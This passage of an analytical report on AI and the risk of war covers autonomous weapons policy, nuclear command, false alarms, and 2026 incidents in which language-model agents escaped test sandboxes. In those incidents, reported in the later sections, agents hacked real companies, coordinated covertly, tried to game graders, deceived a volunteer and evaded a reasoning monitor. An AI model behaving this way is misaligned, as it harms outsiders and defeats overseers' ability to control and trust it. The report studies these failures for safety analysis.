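A drone on patrol in a disputed area would have a harder task. Scharre notes that commanders can give people ambiguous orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means when a rival's ship comes close. He is not confident that an AI would understand the consequences as a person would. It is easy to program a drone to fire only at ships within 500 metres, but a rival captain may cross that line just to get a better look.

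### Cyber operations and planning

Armed forces are giving AI tasks that include orchestrating cyberattacks, according to Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Governments publish very little about who approves each step of such an attack.

In one of the few detailed accounts, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at four to six important points in each campaign, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking in. The hackers were stealing information, which would not by itself start an armed conflict. But a state could use the same method to prepare an attack on a power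 grid, with people approving stages of the operation rather than individual actions.

Armed forces also use language models to write reports and compare plans. The best-documented dangerous case is the one Biddle described, involving an intelligence report about a Chinese ship. In such work, an official usually has more time than a missile crew and can read the original intelligence. But a report can pass through several offices after a model writes the first draft, so the official may not know there is anything to check.

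### Russian and Chinese positions

Russia has told the United Nations that human control is an important constraint on AI weapons and that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But it accepts many ways of exercising that control and opposes putting terms like "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition. Under such a loose standard, Russia could argue that an officer controls a V2U by deciding to launch it. Russia is also pursuing drone swarms, as its strategy for uncrewed aviation confirms.

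China has no comparable record from a recent war, so the public evidence is mainly demonstrations, writings and official statements. In a white paper of November 2025, the government said that people must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. Scharre writes that some Chinese scholars have discussed a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. These writings show that Chinese experts take the possibility seriously, but not how much authority the Chinese military gives its machines.

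### American rules on autonomous weapons

Senior American officers often say that they want a human in the loop, but Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, says this is not official policy. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that they approve each target. A commander might satisfy the rule by deciding that a drone may attack tanks in a certain valley for the next two hours.

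Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the experiments about automation bias and nuclear threats, was the official in charge when the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic settings against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more instructions. Operators must have clear ways to switch it on and off, and lawyers must review it.

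Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A weapon needs a new review if a later change to its algorithms or intended targets takes it beyond what the officials approved.

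Some weapons are exempt from these senior reviews. They include semi-autonomous weapons and systems that defend bases or crewed ships from sudden attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, which could matter in the example of the two navies' submarines in a strait. The directive excludes cyber capabilities entirely.

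It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which appears to leave out most targeting and planning software. A program that proposes 1,000 targets a day could avoid a review that a single drone would need. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from detection to attack, as a weapon system. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Pentagon says little about which weapons it has reviewed, DefenseScoop (2026) reports, so outsiders can't easily judge how strictly it applies the current rules.

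In 2026 the Trump administration began to change these policies. In his AI strategy of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The directive permits autonomous weapons, so requiring lawful use does not rule them out.

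President Trump then signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June to speed up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, which fell in early September. The memorandum does not authorise machines to start attacks on their own. It requires AI to be reliable and controllable and to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. It also orders agencies to prevent any company from disabling or changing, without government approval, an AI system that American forces depend on.

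The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. That would put many more machines in the field, but it would not necessarily change who may order an attack.

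### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

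On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. The 180-day limit suggests that the Pentagon expected some of the products to be hard to replace.

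Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. She found that the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with the company was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling did not overturn Lin's because it addressed a different legal basis, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

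On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court appeared not to have decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

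Both rulings concern the government's power over its suppliers, not whether a language model should control a weapon. Even if Anthropic wins, its restrictions would cover only its own models, and the June memorandum tells agencies to buy from several companies. A supplier can refuse to take part, but that does little to limit what a military does with other companies' AI.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. A commander would also have reason to worry if a supplier could withdraw an essential system during a war. But Amodei's objection was partly about reliability, and a use can be lawful even if the system is likely to fail. If suppliers cannot restrict such uses, safety depends more on the Pentagon's own reviews, which it was rewriting at the same time.

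### AI in nuclear command and control

AI could do some of the work of nuclear command and control long before anyone considers a launch. Software can search satellite images for mobile launchers, combine signals from radars, and help officers judge whether a warning is real. Scharre says nuclear forces already use automation in many places. He thinks there is a legitimate case for more, because leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning, and faster processing could give them longer to think.

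He describes the designers' problem as an "always/never dilemma". Nuclear weapons must always work when a leader gives a valid order, but must never go off or launch without one. An extra safeguard against unauthorised use might also block a genuine order. AI could ease this dilemma if it made warnings and communications more reliable, but even a rare software error matters in a system that must almost never fail.

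Governments reveal little about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear operations. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association said in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, that this integration was under way. In a factsheet it reviewed the same month, the association was more cautious, writing that armed forces are adding AI to all their operations, "potentially" including nuclear command.

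The factsheet also collects the statements of the seven nuclear-armed states that have pledged to keep people in control. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not made this pledge.

| State | What its government has said |
|---|---|
| United States | There will be a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (2026) |
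| United Kingdom | Human political control will continue "at all times" (2022), and people will be involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions (2022) |
| France | The same commitment on informing and carrying out decisions, made jointly with the UK and US (2022) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", under strict political and military oversight (2026) |
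| China | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a joint statement with the US (2024) |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |
| Israel | No known commitment |
| North Korea | No known commitment |

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be awkward for it to make a public promise about their use. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The law does not state that a machine would launch the weapons, and "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers.

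The American, British and French commitments cover both the decision and the information critical to it. China's and India's statements cover only the decision, so they would allow software to conclude without human review that an attack had begun, as long as a person then decided how to respond.

None of these statements is enforceable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms for human control. The European Leadership Network suggests that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to ignore it. By that standard, a president who receives a three-page summary five minutes before a missile is due to land may not be in control, even if they are in the loop.

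National rules can also change. Trump's June memorandum cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from critical nuclear decisions. The American commitment remains in a report the administration published in May 2026 and in the defence law for fiscal year 2025, in which Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

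AI can also affect nuclear decisions without being part of nuclear command systems. Researchers at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI (2025) warn that conventional weapons with AI could attack the sensors and communications on which nuclear forces depend. A state that feared this might plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, leaving its leaders less time to check whether the warning was false. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons does not restrict AI in the cruise missiles or drones that might cause this fear.

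### What each route to war still lacks

Leaders could choose war because of AI without giving machines any new authority. Armed forces already have tools that let them strike hundreds of targets in a day, and a government that watched the opening of the Iran war might conclude that it could win its own war quickly. That could be a mistake, since destroying 900 targets does not make an enemy surrender. The Iran war is evidence that the capability exists, but nothing in the public record shows that confidence in AI caused the decision to attack.

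Few obstacles remain to stop misleading AI advice from leading to the use of force. Language models and targeting systems already inform people who can order force, and those people's approval provides the legal authority. It is uncertain how often AI advice reaches heads of government, and whether they would follow it into a new war. That would be a much larger decision than an officer's approval of a target in Gaza.

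Automatic defences and a few types of drone can already find targets and fire on them without a specific human order. Their owners limit where and when they may fire, and no government is known to have authorised a machine to begin hostilities. But a machine could still start a conflict if it is allowed to fire in a place where a rival's forces may appear. Most of today's autonomous drones operate in a war that is already under way, where one more mistaken attack changes little. The same drones would be more dangerous patrolling the Taiwan Strait in peacetime.

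An AI outside human control has no authority to use weapons and, as far as is publicly known, no access to them. A V2U that picks its own target is autonomous for only one flight. It cannot refuel itself or recruit other weapons, and it is destroyed when it explodes. The AI systems that can make long plans are mostly language-model agents, and no public evidence shows that any armed force has given one lasting control over weapons. Access to weapons may become easier to gain as armed forces buy more uncrewed weapons and link them to the same software.

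## False alarms, mistaken fire and AI systems that left their test environments

No machine's mistake has clearly started a war between states. But machines have reported missile attacks that were not happening, fired on aircraft from their own side, and broken into companies their operators did not intend to target. Some of these errors went no further because a person doubted the machine, and others only because the victim was an ally or a private company.

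### Two false nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet nuclear attack on the United States. Someone had fed data for a training exercise, usually described as a tape, into the live warning system. Fighter jets took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without President Carter on board. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles, found no sign of an attack, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

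The officers could dismiss the alarm because they had other evidence that did not depend on the faulty computer. They also had little reason to expect an attack, since the Soviet Union was not threatening one that week. Soviet leaders learned of the false alarm afterwards, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain.

The Soviet Union's own false alarm, in September 1983, came at a worse time. Earlier that month a Soviet pilot had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and NATO was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. Malvisi (2026), in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, recounts how the Oko satellite system reported on 26 September that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, broke protocol by refusing to report a confirmed strike, reasoning that a real American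 first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's reasoning was sensible but not conclusive, since an attacker might have started with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. He had no power to launch anything himself. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet leaders would have had to order retaliation before their ground radars could show that nothing was coming. Nobody knows how likely those later steps were.

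Neither warning system used AI in today's sense, and AI could introduce errors of its own. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warns that military algorithms fail where the data are poorest and the stakes are highest. Nuclear warning is an extreme example because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack for an AI to learn from. Developers would have to train it on simulations much like the one that caused the 1979 alarm.

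AI might still have handled both alarms better than the old computers. A good system could have compared the satellite and radar data within seconds and flagged the disagreement. But it could instead have combined them into a single assessment, such as an 85% chance of attack, leaving the duty officer with no independent evidence to check it against.

### Why a record of safe alarms can mislead

These episodes don't prove that people will catch a machine's error in time. If an alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be few historians left to write about it, so anyone who studies the record will find only alarms that ended well, however likely war was.

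Suppose there have been five equally serious alarms, each with a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war. The chance of getting through all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the world did get through, people would always look back on a perfect record. Even without this survivorship bias, five alarms are too few to measure the risk. If each had a 45% chance of causing a war, all five would still end safely about 5% of the time.

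The bias is only partial. RAND researchers who studied extinction argued that even a full nuclear exchange would leave many survivors, and some of them would presumably learn how it began. The absence of such a war is therefore some evidence that the chance per alarm was not very high. Secrecy may also make past alarms look more dangerous than they were. Governments have little reason to publicise alarms that officers dismissed at once, and if there were fifty of those for every alarm like Petrov's, the average alarm was much less dangerous than the famous ones.

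### Mistaken and unordered fire

Armed forces have more experience of machines that misidentify a single aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 23 March, the computer of a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery did not receive the jet's identification signal. Its crew thought they were under attack and had very little time, so they accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen on board.

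On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while they were in automatic mode, and they fired. The Tornado's crew died partly because of automation bias, since people approved a shot that the computer had wrongly recommended. The F/A-18 shooting was closer to a machine firing without orders, although people had chosen the mode that allowed it.

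In between, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked onto his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. An exchange between two enemies could begin the same way, with one side's automated system tracking an aircraft and the pilot firing at it. This incident ended at once because the pilot and the Patriot crew answered to the same commanders, who could find out what had happened. If a Patriot had shot down a Russian jet during a peacetime standoff, Moscow would have had to decide whether to believe an American apology.

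The evidence is much weaker for what some news reports called the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts described fighting in Libya the year before. The panel said the UN-recognised government's forces had pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, using drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target. It wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

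However, the panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or anyone who died in one. Its description covered several kinds of drone and mostly concerned what the weapons were programmed to do. The manufacturer has said an operator must approve each attack. The report is reasonable evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but poor evidence that it attacked anyone on its own. Even if it did, the attack did not start the civil war, which had been going on for years.

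AI's role is also unclear in one of the deadliest mistakes of the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American newspapers reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated targeting data, which still showed the school as part of the base.

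That explanation doesn't require AI, because officers have bombed the wrong building before because of old information. American forces were using the Maven system to find and rank targets in Iran, so software may have handled the same data. But that doesn't prove that AI selected the school, or that officers would have noticed the mistake without it. A more defensible concern is that software lets an old error in a database reach a strike list faster. The war had already begun, so the strike could make it worse but could not have started it.

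### The breakouts of 2026

Unlike the Patriot batteries, which people had armed and positioned, the AI systems that caused alarm in the summer of 2026 had no weapons. They were language-model agents taking tests of hacking skill, and they entered real computers that were not part of the tests.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing several models in an environment supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got out, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used accounts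 on four other services. The company says its customers' data was not affected.

Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reflects how the news media described the case. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, whereas "rogue" suggests an AI with plans of its own. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept hacking because they inferred that the grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the additional hacking did not improve their scores.

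OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". One agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could draw one another into behaviour that nobody intended. It suggests that armed forces that want to connect many AI agents could miss how the group will behave if they test each agent alone.

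OpenAI also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, so they repaired the system and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had internet access again. The company now calls the episode a "warning shot" because the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

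OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. As a result, the models reached real companies while following the tests' fictional scenarios.

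The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case in July. It had given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took the other 17. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused.

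| Models | What they reached | Known harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Hugging Face, accounts on four other services and OpenAI's own research cluster | Theft of credentials and some private data | Hugging Face, within days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the test's fictional target | Bulk download of user data and deletion of records | Anthropic, when it reviewed old tests in July |
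| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that installed its malicious software, and a security company's systems | Theft of credentials and access to a database | Anthropic, in the same review |
| An internal Anthropic research model | One company's online application | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, in the same review |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, in August, seven months later |
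| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's tests | A public software project and people connected with it | None that AISI could find | AISI, about three days after it began |

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case at Meta, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

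Public accounts of AI systems leaving their test environments may omit quiet cases that nobody discovered, while a breakout that ended in disaster would probably be remembered. The record of nuclear alarms has the opposite bias. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January case. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but less so about tests at companies that have not searched their records.

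### Recklessness without a hidden plan

Anthropic at first saw its incidents more as operational failures than as a problem with the models' motives. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company largely took this at face value. After a closer study, Anthropic revised that judgement in September, concluding that Claude had shown two kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

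Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 really took the internet for a simulation by restarting the model at different points in the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

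Mythos 5 treated real companies as part of an exercise, the reverse of the 1979 mistake, when a computer presented an exercise as an attack. Military AI trained mostly in simulations could also be prone to mistaking real targets for simulated ones, although a hacking test is only indirect evidence of how a weapon would behave. A commander could reduce the risk by stating clearly which targets are real and permitted, which Anthropic's instructions did not do. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

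The internal research model looked more responsible, because it stopped once it realised that its target was real. But when the researchers reran the incident, it usually kept attacking, and they concluded that it may have stopped by luck. In a simulated version of Mythos 5's test, newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so these rates may not predict what they would do elsewhere.

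In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The cases therefore give little support to the theory that AI will fight people to protect lasting goals of its own, but they do support the simpler concern that an AI given a narrow task may harm outsiders to complete it.

The finding about concealment does not cover AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people and organisations. In one, after someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered taking on a new identity. No one had told it to deceive anyone. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent may have thought its deception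 was part of a game, though the volunteer who received its messages could not have known whether it did.

Monitoring can fail for a related reason. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A military that used AI to supervise other AI would also have to choose whether to judge a system by its explanation or its actions.

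### METR's review of the risk

Whether such behaviour could lead to a catastrophe depends partly on what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, partly because the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and because severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

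In October the evaluation group METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

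METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto or redact what they published, but it made no redactions. METR has begun a separate investigation of the four incidents, with much wider access to records and staff.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but their explanation matters more. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if they become no more inclined to cause harm. The breakouts also show that a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still be strong enough to break into several companies without their noticing. That ability might be enough to bring two governments into conflict, because the governments would supply the weapons.

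### Whether an accident could look like an attack

None of the known breakouts came close to starting a conflict. The victims were companies, private individuals and software volunteers, and the damage was mostly stolen data. Hugging Face repaired its systems and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Governments have treated the cases mainly as a matter for regulators. By October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models, and on 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations.

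A victim may know very little at first. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had established that an autonomous AI system carried out the intrusion, but it did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. The statement refers throughout to an "attacker". Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but no way to know that the intrusion came from another AI company's tests until OpenAI made the connection four days after the disclosure.

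Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company then switched to an open model running on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

Deliberate attacks can leave similar evidence. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune on one such attack, a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Chinese state hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further deliberate misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. At least some of Claude's accidental intrusions happened in the same months. A victim who correctly identified Claude as the intruder would still not know whether a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a badly configured test was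 responsible.

The best evidence of intent is in the developer's records, which contain the model's instructions and written reasoning. Victims see only what the model did to their computers. But the records are not always easy to interpret, as Anthropic found when it had to revise its first account of its own models.

Even if investigators traced an intrusion to a government's computers, that would not prove the government had ordered it. AISI is part of the British government, and its AI agents were acting against real people outside the government. If an agent had damaged a foreign ministry's network, investigators might have traced the damage to the British state and wrongly concluded that the government had ordered it.

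A more dangerous version could happen during a crisis over Taiwan. Suppose an agent being tested at a Chinese laboratory enters an American network that carries missile warnings. American officials trace it to China, and Beijing replies that it was an accident. A government preparing to attack would say the same, so the reply alone would be weak evidence. China could hand over the agent's records, but these might expose valuable secrets about its AI. This is the problem of private information in Fearon's theory.

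Governments have disbelieved such explanations before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington blamed faulty maps and targeting errors, and Beijing rejected the explanation. The two countries did not go to war, which suggests that a deadly mistake need not start one even when the victim thinks it was deliberate. But China had no reason to think the bombing was the first step in an attack on its nuclear forces, whereas an intrusion into a warning network could create that fear.

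Some features of an AI accident might help investigators recognise it. The agents that entered Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a hacking test and copied some private test data into a public dataset, which a spy would be unlikely to do. Governments often discover foreign hackers in their networks and rarely respond with force. But experts disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, according to the foreword to the IST survey.

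A quick admission by the developer could also help, especially if it reached the other government before the intrusion became public. But the developer would first have to know what its system had done. OpenAI's agents began using Hugging Face credentials on about 10 July, and the company did not connect the activity to its agents until 20 July. By contrast, NORAD's officers took six minutes to rule out an attack in 1979, because they knew which instruments to check.

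## When experts expect human-level AI and autonomous military systems

No major survey appears to give expert estimates of the year when AI could start a war. Researchers have asked when AI will match human abilities, or when armed forces will field particular systems, and readers infer a date for war from the answers. Some research instead examines how war could affect AI. For the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), more than 350 foreign policy experts considered how a conflict between the United States and China would change AI, among other questions. Fifty-three percent thought such a conflict would concentrate the most advanced capabilities in fewer hands.

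Forecasts of human-level AI are a poor guide to when AI could start a war. An AI that started a war for its own ends would probably have to be close to human-level, but reaching that level would not give it weapons. Leaders who trusted AI too much, or a drone that fired without orders, could start a war long before AI reaches human level.

### What American security practitioners expect

In the IST survey, the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2032. Of the respondents, 63% saw at least a 50% chance by 2032, and 80% did by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected the 111 completed answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They asked about "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents could also give the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of such systems.

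The median forecast for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence was 2038, and the median gap between the two events was five years. But twenty respondents answered that the transition would never happen, and the median depends on how analysts treat these answers. Suppose 80 people give a year and 20 answer "never". The median falls just after the 40th-earliest answer if the "never" answers are excluded and just after the 50th if they are included, which could be several years later.

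Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in government, and those who had served had a median of ten years' experience. But they were not typical officials, since more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. People who expect AI to transform security are more likely to choose such work, and probably more likely to answer over 70 questions about it for $150. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its known position could have influenced who agreed to take part, though that doesn't show that the answers are biased.

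Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, for example a 50% chance by 2030 but only a 10% chance by 2035. The team kept their middle year and discarded the other two. A few careless answers don't affect the median much, but the survey's estimate of how uncertain people are is based on fewer respondents.

Others objected to the question itself. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote, and several suspected companies of defining human-level AI in ways that attract investment. Respondents split 39% to 39% over whether reliable warning signs would come before such a system. Without such signs, a government might not learn that a rival had human-level AI until after it was built, or might attack a rival that was far from building it.

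The survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had broken into its servers, so the forecast dates do not reflect the breakouts that became public that summer. However, several respondents wrote that they had already shortened their forecasts in recent months.

These dates could affect the risk of a preventive war. An official who expects a rival to have human-level AI in 2032 has a stronger reason to sabotage or attack that rival before then, while one who expects it in 2050 can wait to see what happens. The survey covers only Americans, and nobody has published comparable answers from the Chinese officials whose expectations matter just as much.

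### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The project began in June 2025 and is due to last three years, with new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Members of the public and superforecasters answer the same questions.

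Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, not for knowledge of the subject. Most of those on the panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The rest earned the title on a public forecasting site. Their record of predicting elections and border disputes a few months or a year ahead gives some reason, though not a strong one, to trust their judgement about AI in 2047.

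*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers about human-level AI from April and May 2026. To count as human-level, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. For example, if a lawyer's hour costs $100, the AI must do the same work for $500 or less.

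The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's central year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a central year of 2047.

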